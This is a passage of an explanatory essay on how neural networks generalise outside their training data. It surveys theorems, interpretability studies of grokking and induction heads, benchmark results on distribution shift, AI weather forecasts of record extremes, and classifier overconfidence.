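The example of the red pixel suggests a weaker requirement, and Aaronson and colleagues prove a theorem along these lines. They assume that the right answer depends on only a few of the input's features, and that the learner considers only rules that use equally few. After enough examples, any such rule that fits them all will also work in deployment, provided that the two distributions match on the features that the true rule uses and on those that the learned rule uses. Everything else may change arbitrarily. A second version requires only coverage of those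 features, with the penalty described above. The learner does not need to know beforehand which features matter, and searching for them takes little extra data. The part of the data requirement due to the search only doubles when the number of features rises from a thousand to a million.

Their inspiration is a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. An object is "grue" if it is green until some future date and blue from then on. Every emerald examined so far fits both "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue". But the grue rule depends on the date as well as the kind of stone, so a learner limited to one feature will choose the green rule.

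Landgrebe and Smith complain that nobody can sample the conversations of the future. No dataset covers future dates, whether it contains conversations or emeralds. By this theorem, the gap does no harm if neither the true rule nor the learned one depends on the date. Landgrebe and Smith would answer that the rules of conversation do change with time, which may be so. Their complaint depends on that claim, because a lack of future examples does not by itself show that a learned system will fail.

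The theorem's weak point is its condition on the learned rule. If a feature never varied in training, a learner might have used it without anyone noticing. Limiting the number of features prevents some of these accidents, but not all. In the blood test that compared older patients with university students, the rule "older men are ill" is as simple as one based on a trace of the disease. It fits the data, but the theorem gives no guarantee that it will work for healthy older men, because age and health were combined differently in training.

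### Mechanisms that stay the same

Comparing data from several places can sometimes expose such a shortcut. Some theorists propose looking for the causal mechanism behind the labels, on the grounds that causal relationships persist when incidental correlations change. A disease that produces a certain protein should do so in every hospital, while the scanner used for the sickest patients can differ between hospitals.

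Martin Arjovsky and colleagues turned this idea into a training method, invariant risk minimisation, in 2019. The network learns a representation, meaning a selection or transformation of its input, under the constraint that a single classifier on top of it must be the best possible in every training environment. Suppose half the patients in each of two hospitals are ill. The protein test agrees with the diagnosis for 80% of patients in both, while the choice of scanner agrees with it for 95% in the first hospital and 85% in the second. On the pooled data, the scanner predicts the diagnosis correctly 90% of the time, so ordinary training would favour the scanner over the protein. But patients sent to the scanner associated with illness have a 95% risk in the first hospital and an 85% risk in the second, and no single classifier can give both estimates. A positive protein test indicates the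 same 80% risk everywhere, so the protein satisfies the constraint. In a third hospital, where the choice of scanner agrees with the diagnosis for only 10% of patients, the invariant model would still be right 80% of the time.

If predictions based on the scanner had been right for 90% of patients in both training hospitals, the scanner would have looked as invariant as the protein, and more accurate. The method needs environments that differ in the misleading feature but share the same mechanism. Zhao lists other ways it can fail, such as having too few environments, or learning a representation that is invariant because it discards nearly everything useful. The exact constraint is also hard to enforce in a large network, so programmers use a penalty that approximates it.

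Methods that learn from several environments and then face a new one have a mixed record in practice. DomainBed, a testbed by Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, compares such methods. Zhao reads DomainBed and a similar benchmark, WILDS, as showing that model selection, data coverage and equal tuning effort can matter as much as the choice of method. A published gain over ordinary training may therefore come more from careful tuning than from invariance. This counts against the available methods, but it does not refute the causal idea, because a benchmark's environments may not vary the features that would have exposed the mechanism.

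*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents a theorem that ordinary training relies on spurious correlations wherever the training data contain them, and so fails in environments where they change. It concludes that, without causal assumptions, no algorithm can generalise "uniformly over all possible environment variations". That is a much higher standard than is needed for a diagnostic network, which only has to work in the next hospital, where scanners may well be used in the same way.

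*Exactness at Inference* (2026) claims that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if it computes something structurally equivalent to the mechanism that generated the data. This is plausible if generalising means getting exact results for arbitrary inputs, as in long addition, but it is too strong for classification. A network that estimates a sick patient's risk at 70% when the true risk is 90% has the mechanism wrong, but it still classifies the patient correctly if the threshold is 50%.

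A more modest line of work, which Zhao calls testable learning with distribution shift, gives the learner labelled source data and unlabelled target data. The learner must either produce a model with low error or reject the target data as too different. The guarantee of low error applies only when the learner accepts the target data.

### Which assumptions are necessary

Each of the three senses of "representative" can support a guarantee under suitable assumptions. Matched data are enough if the sample is large relative to the variety of models the learner can choose from. Covering data are enough if, in addition, the labelling rule stays the same and no important kind of case is too rare. Data with shared structure can be enough if the learned rule depends only on features the data cover, or on a mechanism that is the same everywhere.

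None of these theorems shows that a model needs matched or covering data to succeed. The even-numbered houses and the yellow pixel are both outside the training data, and a model can be right about them. Proving that it will be right requires an assumption that links training to deployment, and even with matched data we have to assume that the distribution will stay the same. A guarantee requires grounds for believing the assumption, but a model can succeed without them if the assumption is true and the learner's bias suits it. A network biased towards simple rules will do well wherever the relevant rules are simple in the same sense, even if nobody can show in advance that they are.

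The theorems therefore leave the critics' central premise open. To show that networks cannot succeed without covering data, a critic would have to show that their biases do not fit the world beyond the training set. That depends on how trained networks in fact extrapolate, which no theorem about all possible learners can determine. (A claimed proof that learning human-like behaviour is intractable is a separate matter, since it concerns the amount of computation and not a change of distribution.)

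## How can a network be right about inputs unlike its training data?

In the simplest case researchers have studied, networks fail outside their training data. Many networks consist of ReLU units (short for "rectified linear unit"). Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Plotted against a single input, its output is a flat line and a sloping line that meet at a kink. A network of these units can approximate a smooth curve by placing many kinks along it, much as a polygon with many short sides approximates a circle.

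Suppose a network learns x² from examples with x between -1 and 1. Near x = 1 the curve has a slope of about 2. Without examples beyond that point, training doesn't teach the network to keep curving, so its output continues roughly in a straight line. At x = 3 it outputs about 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, but the right answer is 9. At x = 10 it outputs about 19 instead of 100.

In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved that this behaviour is general for two-layer ReLU networks in an idealised setting, with infinitely many units and infinitely small training steps. The network's output approaches a straight line in every direction away from the origin. In their experiments with ordinary networks, the line began almost immediately outside the training range, and the networks generally failed to extrapolate squares, cosines and square roots. This is the kind of failure the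 critics describe, and extra examples between -1 and 1 would not prevent it.

The same networks extrapolate well when the true function is itself linear, provided the training data cover every direction from the origin, though not necessarily every distance. Errors outside the training range were much larger when one input never varied in training or took only negative values.

### Building in part of the answer

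Changing the architecture can fix the failure on x². When Xu and colleagues replaced the ReLU units with units that square their input, a two-layer network extrapolated quadratic functions well, but a four-layer network did not, because repeated squaring produces higher powers.

Finding the shortest route through a road network is one example. The shortest distance to a town can be found by adding, for each neighbouring town, the shortest distance to that neighbour and the length of the connecting road, then taking the smallest total. A graph neural network, which passes information between connected points, can repeat this calculation from town to town. If the architecture takes the minimum over neighbours, the trained part only has to learn to add two numbers. Addition is linear, so the network can still do it correctly for roads much longer than any in training. Xu and colleagues found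 that such networks extrapolated better than ones that summed over neighbours, where the trained part had to learn a non-linear function. The training graphs still mattered, and errors were larger when all of them were very sparse or very dense.

Changing the inputs can have the same effect. To predict the motion of bodies under gravity, a network normally receives their masses, positions and velocities. Xu and colleagues also gave it, for each pair of bodies, the mass of one divided by the square of the distance between them, and the direction of the pull. These quantities follow from the masses and positions, so they added no information. But they made the network's task nearly linear, and its predictions for unfamiliar masses and distances improved.

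The engineers arguably did the hard part of the generalising by choosing the right architecture or inputs, which Xu and colleagues say often takes expert knowledge or a long search. Still, these experiments show that two networks can learn from the same examples and both do well within the training range, yet differ greatly beyond it. The range of the training data therefore does not by itself determine whether a network fails outside it.

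### The convex hull

People often describe the limits of neural networks by saying that they "only interpolate". When the input is a single number, interpolation means that the new case lies between the smallest and largest training examples. When there are many inputs, it usually means that the new case lies in the convex hull of the training examples, which is the set of all their weighted averages. The convex hull of three points on a sheet of paper is the triangle with those points as its corners.

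Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argued that networks hardly ever interpolate by this definition. A photograph lies outside the hull if some weighted sum of its pixel values is higher than the same sum for every training photograph. With thousands of pixels, there are so many sums that a new photograph is almost certain to be extreme in at least one. If points are spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, enclosing a typical new point takes roughly 2^(d/2)/d examples, according to an older theorem. That is about 11 trillion examples for 100 dimensions, and a small colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions.

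Even when the hull is built from the features that a network computes instead of from raw pixels, most test images fall outside it unless only a few features are used. Balestriero and colleagues took an ImageNet-trained network that describes each image with 512 numbers and tested random selections of those numbers. With ten numbers, 90% of ImageNet test images fell inside the hull of the training images. With twenty, 26% did, and with thirty, 1% did.

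This makes "networks only interpolate" a poor description of image classifiers, at least in the convex-hull sense. They are right about a great many images outside the hull. (*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, the 2020 paper that introduced the REx training method, had already noted that generalising in high dimensions requires extrapolation in this sense even when the distribution stays the same.)

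But the result does not show that networks can handle new kinds of case, because the test images came from the same collections as the training images. Under the hull definition, an ordinary new picture of a cat counts as extrapolation, just as an X-ray would. An image inside the hull can also be unfamiliar. The average of two training photographs, one of a cat and one of a lorry, lies inside by definition, but it looks like a double exposure and may resemble nothing in the training set.

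Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that the activity in a network's last hidden layer varies in only a few dimensions. When he compressed the activity to those dimensions, most test images did fall inside the hull. Yet he too concluded that being inside the hull did not seem to be the relevant criterion. Someone who says that networks only interpolate therefore needs another definition of "between". If it means "close to the training data in whatever space makes the network succeed", every success would count as interpolation by definition.

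### Ten shapes and ten colours

Some unfamiliar cases consist of familiar parts, and here it is possible to prove that a model will be right. Suppose a workshop sells wooden blocks in ten shapes and ten colours, and the price of a block is an amount for its shape plus an amount for its colour. There are a hundred kinds of block. A customer who knows the price of a circle in all ten colours, and of the other nine shapes in red, knows nineteen prices and can work out the other eighty-one. If a red circle costs 5, a red star 8 and a blue circle 7, then:

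```
blue star = red star + blue circle − red circle = 8 + 7 − 5 = 10
```

The customer needs at least nineteen prices to work out the rest. There are twenty unknown amounts, but adding 1 to every shape's amount and subtracting 1 from every colour's would leave all the prices unchanged, so nineteen independent prices are enough. The choice of prices also matters. Suppose the customer knows all twenty-five prices for the first five shapes in the first five colours, and all twenty-five for the other five shapes in the other five colours. Those fifty prices aren't enough to work out the price of a shape from the first group in a colour from the second, because no known price connects the two groups.

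The calculation also assumes that each block's price is the sum of the separate amounts. If the workshop charged extra for particular combinations, the nineteen prices would not constrain the prices of the remaining blocks.

Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, proved a general version for data made in two steps. Separate functions first produce the components, and a composition function then combines them. Their example is an image of two small figures, or sprites, where a program draws each sprite separately and lays one over the other. A model that fits the training distribution perfectly will also be right about every new combination if:

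- the model combines its components with the same composition function as the process that made the data;
- every value of each component that occurs in deployment also occurs somewhere in training;
- the training combinations vary enough to reveal what each component contributes;
- the functions are smooth, and there is at least one training case where the model's components are known to be correct.

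In the additive case, the proof works because changing the first component has the same effect on the output whatever the second component is. A model can therefore learn that effect from one set of combinations and apply it to all the others. When sprites overlap, the third condition is harder to meet because the front sprite hides part of the back one, and each pixel of the back sprite has to be visible in at least one training image.

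Wiedemer and colleagues tested this with training images in which one sprite kept a standard form and the other varied freely. They measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for a model that always outputs the average. An ordinary network scored 0.948 on familiar combinations and -0.50 over all combinations, which is worse than outputting the average. A network with the two-step structure built in scored 0.957 on familiar combinations and 0.951 over all combinations. The ordinary network had enough capacity, since it reached 0.931 when its training images were a random sample of all combinations.

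The researchers then violated the conditions one at a time. When they left out a range of positions for one sprite, the structured network's errors were concentrated in that range. When the two sprites were always so close together that parts of the back one were never visible, the overall score fell to 0.589. A third network, which treated transparency differently, violated the condition on variation and still scored 0.979, so the conditions are sufficient for success but not all necessary.

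The first condition is the hardest to meet outside such experiments. Wiedemer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the composition function of language in advance, so a model would have to learn it. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, examined whether image networks find an additive structure on their own. They proved that if a network's internal description of an image is the sum of a part for shape and a part for colour, and these parts are sufficiently independent, two combinations per shape and per colour are enough. That is twenty of the hundred kinds of block. But networks that they trained from scratch developed a strongly additive description only after training on more than about three-quarters of the combinations. The structure of the data would have allowed much better generalisation than the training achieved.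 (Whether larger datasets close this gap in practice is a separate question.)

### Memorising first and calculating later

Researchers have also found networks that learned a suitable structure without anyone building it in. The best-understood example is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, so that 8 + 7 = 3 on a twelve-hour clock. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) describes a typical experiment with a 113-hour clock. Of the 12,769 pairs of numbers to add, the network trains on a random 30% (about 3,830) and is tested on the rest.

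A network soon gets every training pair right but fails on nearly all the test pairs. If training continues long after that point, test accuracy can rise steeply. Alethea Power and colleagues reported this delayed generalisation in 2022 and called it grokking.

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues took such a network apart to see how it worked. As *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) recounts, networks of this kind place the numbers around a circle, so that adding becomes rotating. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) gives the calculation. For inputs a and b, the network scores each possible answer c by adding up a few cosines with different frequencies k:

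```
score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)
```

For the right answer, a + b − c is either 0 or 113, so every cosine equals 1 and the score is at its maximum. The frequency k = 1 alone would hardly separate neighbouring answers, because the cosine for an answer that is off by one is still 0.998. With k = 30 that cosine drops to about -0.10, so combining frequencies makes the right answer stand out.

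One explanation for the delay involves weight decay, a common training setting that keeps pushing all parameters towards zero. According to *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), Varma and colleagues (2023) proposed that the general calculation gives equally confident answers with smaller parameters than memorising does, and so gradually replaces it. The general calculation may also be present earlier than the test scores suggest. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) extracted the wave patterns from networks that scored only 0.40% and used them to build idealised networks that scored 95.8%. The paper concluded that grokking sharpens a method the network already contains.

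Grokking is weak evidence about inputs unlike the training data, because the test pairs are a random sample from the same table as the training pairs, and each number occurs in dozens of training pairs. But it does show that a real network can fit the same training pairs equally well by memorising the answers or by calculating them.

### Copying from the prompt

Transformers, the networks behind language models, contain components called attention heads. At each position in a text, a head assigns a weight to each earlier position and passes on information from those with the highest weights. This helps explain in-context learning, the ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt without any change to the model's parameters.

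Suppose a story introduces a Mrs Quimbleby and later contains the word "Mrs" again. Two attention heads in successive layers can together predict the name. The first records, at each position, which word came just before it, so the position of "Quimbleby" carries the record "preceded by Mrs". The second, which researchers call an induction head, matches the current word, "Mrs", against these records and copies the word at the matching position. The match depends only on whether two words are the same, so the induction head can work for a name that never occurred in training.

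In *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, Song, Xu and Zhong (2024) trained small transformers on random sequences of 64 tokens, each with a passage of 10 to 19 tokens that occurred twice. Some tokens were much more common than others. In the out-of-distribution test, all tokens were equally common and the repeated passage was 25 tokens long. A two-layer transformer first learned only which tokens were common. This helped on the training distribution but not on the test. After about 2,000 training steps, its errors on both dropped sharply as the two layers began to work together in the way described above. A one-layer transformer never learned more than token frequencies.

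The variety of the training data made a large difference. When Song and colleagues drew the repeated passages from a fixed pool of fewer than about 740, the two-layer transformer did not learn to copy new passages within 20,000 steps, though it could memorise a small pool.

Song and colleagues also tested large pretrained models. In one task, the prompt sorts words into sports, plants and animals, and the model has to classify another word. In a second version, arbitrary symbols replace the category names, so the model has to work out from the prompt what each symbol stands for. Switching off 50 induction heads hardly affected accuracy on the ordinary version but greatly reduced it on the version with symbols. Switching off 50 random heads did much less damage. Song and colleagues suggest that the models rely on memorised facts for familiar prompts and combine those facts with copying for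 unfamiliar ones. If so, a model's performance on familiar prompts may not show which method it can use on unfamiliar ones.

### Following a rule with the roles reversed

Copying a name requires only matching two identical words. Critics such as Marcus mean a more abstract ability, which is to apply a rule to variables regardless of what fills them. In an ABA pattern, for example, the third item repeats the first, and in an ABB pattern it repeats the second. In 1999, Marcus and colleagues used such patterns to argue that the human mind processes symbols.

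Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave such patterns to Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta. After two examples made of random tokens, it completed a third correctly 95% of the time. They identified three groups of attention heads. Those in the early layers mark each token with its role, A or B, according to which other token it matches. Those in the middle layers predict the role that comes next, and those in later layers retrieve the token that fills it. To check that the roles affected the output, the researchers copied internal activity from a run with one rule into a run with the other. This shifted the model's prediction towards the first rule's answer.

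Llama's training text must contain many repeated patterns, so this result cannot show what kind of data the ability requires. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) therefore trained transformers from scratch, using the architecture of the smallest GPT-2. Each five-token prompt contained a three-token example of ABA or ABB, followed by the first two tokens of a second example. The correct completion repeated the fourth token under ABA and the fifth under ABB.

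In the most demanding condition, half the tokens in the vocabulary appeared only in role A during training and the other half only in role B. This made a shortcut possible. A model could ignore the pattern, look up which group the third token belonged to, and choose the fourth or fifth token accordingly. At test time, Li and Webb swapped the two groups:

| Prompt | Group of the third token | Right answer | Answer by the shortcut |
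|---|---|---|---|
| ABA in training | A | fourth token | fourth token |
| ABB in training | B | fifth token | fifth token |
| ABA with roles reversed | B | fourth token | fifth token |
| ABB with roles reversed | A | fifth token | fourth token |

Models with a vocabulary of 100 tokens did almost perfectly on new prompts like those in training but failed when the roles were reversed. Models with larger vocabularies did well on both. Li and Webb argue that diversity makes shortcuts less viable, because learning each token's group is a much bigger task with 10,000 tokens than with 100, while comparing the third token with the first two is equally easy for any vocabulary.

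They also measured whether the models represented the rule separately from the tokens. They took the average difference in internal activity between ABA and ABB prompts, added it to the activity on a new prompt, and counted how often the answer switched to the one the opposite rule would give. When models trained without the fixed roles first reached 95% accuracy, the answer switched in 0% of cases with a vocabulary of 50 tokens, 5% with 100, and nearly 100% with 500 or more. Training on ten rules instead of two raised the figure for 100 tokens from 5% to 95%. Models with small vocabularies also reached high figures if they were trained for long enough, much as in grokking.

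The reversed test is direct evidence against the claim that a network can succeed only if its training data covers the test inputs. When tokens had completely fixed roles in training, no training prompt put any token in the role it had at test time, yet the models with large vocabularies followed the rule. The shortcut fitted every training prompt with either vocabulary size, so success depended on which solution training favoured.

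A plain network without attention heads also passed the reversed test perfectly with 10,000 tokens, although it took about twice as many training steps as the transformer on the basic task. This counts against the view that networks need a separate symbolic program, or even a special architecture, to follow this kind of rule.

The experiment is a weaker answer to Marcus's example of a network that copied binary numbers. That network had never seen a case where the last digit should be 1, whereas every token in Li and Webb's vocabulary had sometimes been the right answer in training. Their models also had only two simple rules to learn, with millions of examples. Like Llama, the models developed heads that identify roles, but they applied the rule by a different mechanism. Li and Webb leave open how such abilities develop in large models trained on mixed data.

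## What happens to accuracy when the data change?

Accuracy usually falls when a system is tested on data from a new source, even when the new data closely resemble the old. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues repeated the steps used to collect ImageNet's test photographs and tested existing classifiers on the new set, ImageNetV2. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. A year later, Logan Engstrom and colleagues traced most of the loss to a subtle bias in the replication, which had let in harder photographs than intended. Correcting for it left 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop unexplained.

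Effects were larger in medical images. WILDS, a benchmark that Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues released in 2021, collects ten datasets with real-world changes. In one of them, a network learns to detect tumours in tissue images from three hospitals. It correctly classified 93% of new images from those hospitals, but only 70% from a hospital missing from its training data. John Zech and colleagues (2018) had found one reason for such losses in chest X-rays. They trained a network to detect pneumonia using X-rays from two hospital systems. About a third of the X-rays from one system showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the other. Networks could identify almost perfectly which system an X-ray came from, and that alone is a good clue to the diagnosis. At the original hospitals, the pneumonia network ranked a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it 93% of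 the time, compared with 82% at a third hospital.

### Accuracy on the line

These losses were surprisingly regular. *Accuracy on the Line* (John Miller and colleagues, 2021) compared many models on photographs, satellite images and pictures from wildlife cameras. For many shifts, plotting each model's accuracy on the shifted data against its accuracy on the original data gives points close to a single line, once both axes are rescaled to spread out values near 0% and 100%. The line was much the same for different architectures, amounts of training data and lengths of training.

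This gives a way to tell whether a model copes with a shift unusually well or is merely a better model all round. Effective robustness is the accuracy on shifted data above what the line predicts:

```
effective robustness of f = (accuracy of f on shifted data) − β(accuracy of f on original data)
```

Here β is the line fitted to ordinary models. If models with 75% accuracy on the original data typically get 60% on the shifted data, one that gets 66% has an effective robustness of 6 points. Rohan Taori and colleagues introduced the measure in 2020 after testing 204 ImageNet models. Most techniques meant to make models robust provided little or no effective robustness to natural shifts. Larger and more varied training data sometimes helped. CLIP, which learned from images and captions on the web, later stood well above the line.

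Critics can point out that better architectures did not remove the loss in accuracy. But networks that score higher on the original data usually also score higher on the shifted data, which would not happen if they learned only quirks of their training distribution.

The relation does not always hold. Miller and colleagues already found it weak for the tissue images in WILDS. Damien Teney and colleagues (2022) then trained a more varied collection of models on such data and found cases where higher accuracy at the original hospitals went with lower accuracy at the new one. An average can also hide a reversal. Take 1,000 shifted images, of which 300 have a misleading background:

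| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original data | 80% | 90% |
| Accuracy on the 700 ordinary images | 70% | 85% |
| Accuracy on the 300 misleading images | 60% | 40% |
| Accuracy on all 1,000 | 67% | 71.5% |

Model B is better overall, as expected from the line, but worse on the subset where the background is misleading. Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) searched standard benchmarks for subsets like this one and sometimes found one containing more than half of the shifted data. A search for exceptions is bound to find some, so the subsets' size is more informative than their existence.

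### Record-breaking weather

It is easier to judge how far a test case lies outside the training data with record-breaking weather than with photographs, because a record is by definition more extreme than anything in the past data for that place. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested GraphCast from Google DeepMind, Pangu-Weather from Huawei and FuXi from a team in Shanghai on such records. These neural networks learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, and use no equations of physics. The researchers compared them with HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which solves equations for the motion of the atmosphere.

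Zhang and colleagues divided the world's land outside Antarctica into 244,450 grid cells. For each cell and calendar month, they looked up the highest and lowest temperature and the highest wind speed from 1979 to 2017. Anything beyond those values in 2018 or 2020 counted as a record. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though a single heatwave can produce many of them in neighbouring cells. (The version of GraphCast that made the 2020 forecasts had also trained on 2018 and 2019, so for that model a few of the "records" may not have been new.)

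Across all of 2020's weather, GraphCast and FuXi forecast temperature better than HRES at most lead times (the time between a forecast and the weather it predicts). All three AI models forecast wind better than HRES at nearly all lead times. For record-breaking weather, HRES had smaller errors than every AI model at almost every lead time, and its advantage was largest at short lead times.

The AI models' forecasts were also consistently too cool for heat records and too warm for cold records, and they predicted too few records of all three kinds. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which a record exceeded the old one, as if the forecasts had a soft limit near the local extreme of the training data. HRES was much less affected. The results for 2018 were similar, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that current AI models have a "structural extrapolation problem".

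### Forecasting an average

The ceiling may also arise because each AI model in the study issues a single forecast, and training by squared error pushes that forecast towards the average of the plausible outcomes. Suppose the record for a town is 39°C, and tomorrow there is a 90% chance of 36°C and a 10% chance of 41°C. The average is 36.5°C. If the record falls, this forecast will be 4.5 degrees too low, even though it is the correct average. Someone who always forecast 41°C in these conditions would be exactly right on the record days but raise a false alarm on the other nine in ten. HRES calculates one possible course of the weather instead of an average, so it reaches extreme values more often.

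Zhang and colleagues knew that selecting days by their outcome can mislead. As a check, they also compared GraphCast and HRES on cases where both had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred, and HRES still did better. But Zhang is also an author of a follow-up that makes the result look less clear. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, scored forecasts for 2022 in several ways. Their results for heat records, over lead times from one to ten days, show why the choice of score matters (Aurora is a newer AI model from Microsoft):

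| Model | Real records it missed | Forecast records that were false alarms | Records forecast per real record |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES did best when only the records that actually occurred were scored. With a score that also penalises false alarms, it did worse than all the AI models at longer lead times, although that score can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss. Biegert and colleagues found that the forecasts contained roughly similar amounts of information about extremes and the models differed mainly in how readily they forecast one.

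The models in the original study were also an "older generation", the meteorologist Leonardo Olivetti said in *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026). Newer AI systems produce an ensemble, a set of different forecasts for the same day, and the share that exceed a record is used as the probability of breaking it. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two of these systems with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble on the heat of 2022. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of heat records were hotter than all 50 of the physics-based forecasts, compared with 9–17% for Google's WeatherNext 2. In London on 19 July 2022, every physics-based forecast made 36 hours ahead was too low, while the AI ensembles gave substantial probability to temperatures near the one that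 occurred.

A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's misses to 9–16%, so physics was not the obstacle. The ensemble's probabilities for records were still less accurate than those of the AI systems, though. The AI ensembles' advantage became inconsistent when Wessel and colleagues used ERA5 as the reference instead of the European Centre's own analysis, but it returned when they used readings from 5,778 weather stations.

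*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI ensembles, also on 2022. All four beat the physics-based ensemble on heat and cold records when ERA5 was the reference, while the results for wind were mixed. For WeatherNext 2's heat forecasts two days ahead, however, about 99% of the improvement came from cases where no record occurred. On the heat records that did occur, its error was 3% larger than that of the physics-based ensemble. It was mainly better at avoiding false alarms, which is a different skill from predicting an unprecedented temperature.

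AI systems can give useful probabilities for values beyond a local record, and the soft ceiling comes at least partly from forecasting averages. Neither finding shows that they can handle a new kind of weather. As Van Velthoven and colleagues point out, a local record may resemble conditions in the training data from other places. For example, a temperature that London has never reached may be ordinary in Madrid. Zhang and colleagues mention that GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024 well, possibly because the rainfall resembled past extremes in other regions.

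An experiment with tropical cyclones separates the two possibilities better. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the AI weather model FourCastNet after removing category 3 to 5 storms from its training data. When they removed these storms everywhere, the model could not accurately forecast category 5 storms. When they removed them from only one ocean basin, it could forecast category 5 storms there with some skill. The network could apply what it had learned about strong storms to a new place, but could not infer the behaviour of strong storms from weak ones. For this model and this kind of storm, the critics were right that success requires training data that cover the type of event being forecast.

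### Wildlife cameras

Biologists have a similar problem with new places. *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis* (O'Shea-Wheller and Murray, 2026) cites a network trained to identify animals on over three million camera-trap images from 18 studies across the United States. It was about 97% accurate on images like those in its training data, but as little as 36% accurate on other collections from the same region. Even if the species is familiar, the distance, angle, background and other animals in the picture vary in too many combinations for any collection to include them all.

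Their article is an argument based on other people's experiments, and they chose striking cases. They argue convincingly that a high benchmark score does not establish accuracy at a new site. But they go too far in claiming that a model has "no ability" to identify objects outside the visual distributions it trained on. Networks that lose a few points on new photographs, or even 23 points at a new hospital, still get most cases right.

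### Failing without warning

An error does less harm if the system's confidence also falls, because somebody can then check the case. Classifiers usually give a probability for each possible answer, but these can be close to 100% for inputs that resemble nothing in the training data. One reason is that ReLU networks extrapolate in straight lines, as Xu and colleagues found. Suppose the score for "cat" rises by 2 with every step away from the data and the score for "dog" rises by 1. After ten steps the scores differ by 10, which the usual formula converts to 99.995% confidence in "cat".

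In *Can AI Detect Life?*, Gupta and Adami (2026) deliberately led a neural network to make confident errors. They used Avida, a simulated world where small computer programs copy themselves and evolve. An earlier exhaustive search of the 5.43 trillion possible nine-instruction programs had found 36,171 that can replicate. Gupta and Adami trained the network on 80% of these replicators and an equal number of random programs that cannot replicate. It was 99.97% accurate on a test set with the same half-and-half mix.

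They then took a program, changed one instruction at random, and kept the change if it raised the network's confidence that the program could replicate. After 150 attempts, the average confidence reached 100%, but none of the resulting programs could replicate. Most were three or four instructions away from a real replicator. They had the typical instructions in the typical places, but not the exact combination needed to replicate. Six other types of classifier were also vulnerable.

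Gupta and Adami conclude that AI could wrongly report life in samples from other planets, though they acknowledge that their experiment only suggests this. The network gave the random starting programs a confidence of about zero, so it did not mistake every non-replicator for a living one. The search found its errors by looking for them, and nothing similar will have happened to a rock from Mars. A more general problem is that half the test programs were replicators, whereas only about one in 150 million possible programs is. The network wrongly accepted 2 of the 3,618 non-replicators in the test. At that rate, it would accept about three billion of all possible programs, and nearly all of them would be false positives. (Two errors are too few for a precise rate, but even a tenth of that number would swamp the real replicators.)

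Developers can train a network to be less confident about unfamiliar inputs. *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2017) penalises the network during training when it does not spread its probabilities evenly over the possible answers for unfamiliar samples. This requires a supply of such samples, and the paper notes that the space of them may be too large to cover. A large and varied set of extra images can still help. In an example from *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020), an ordinary classifier was overconfident about a picture of a chimpanzee, which was not among its categories, while a classifier trained with such extra images had low confidence. The paper also gives mathematical guarantees of low confidence, which also held for other collections of unfamiliar images, with almost no loss of accuracy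 on familiar ones.

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would flag the harmless yellow pixel, and it would miss errors that arise when only the right answers change, as well as ordinary mistakes on familiar inputs. O'Shea-Wheller and Murray cite a study of six medical imaging datasets in which better results on out-of-distribution data did not lead to better detection of errors on familiar data. Tamang and colleagues write that detecting shifts in complicated real-world data still has no established best practice.

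Confidence estimates can fail to transfer to new settings. Sriram, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction transfer does not imply reliability transfer in single-cell foundation models*, examined ten systems that predict how cells respond to interventions. The systems varied widely in how well their confidence estimates separated good predictions from bad ones in a new setting, and a system's predictive accuracy did not indicate how well its estimates would do this. Confidence estimates can still be reliable for extreme events. In Wessel and colleagues' evaluation, heat records occurred 0.97 times as often as WeatherNext 2's probabilities implied, compared with 1.48 times for the uncorrected physics-based ensemble.

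O'Shea-Wheller and Murray recommend testing a model on labelled data from the place where it will be used. For a new wildlife camera, 200 randomly chosen images are usually enough for a biologist to estimate the error rate there to within seven percentage points, though the estimate may no longer hold once snow covers the ground.

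## Does more training data bring generalisation or only familiarity?

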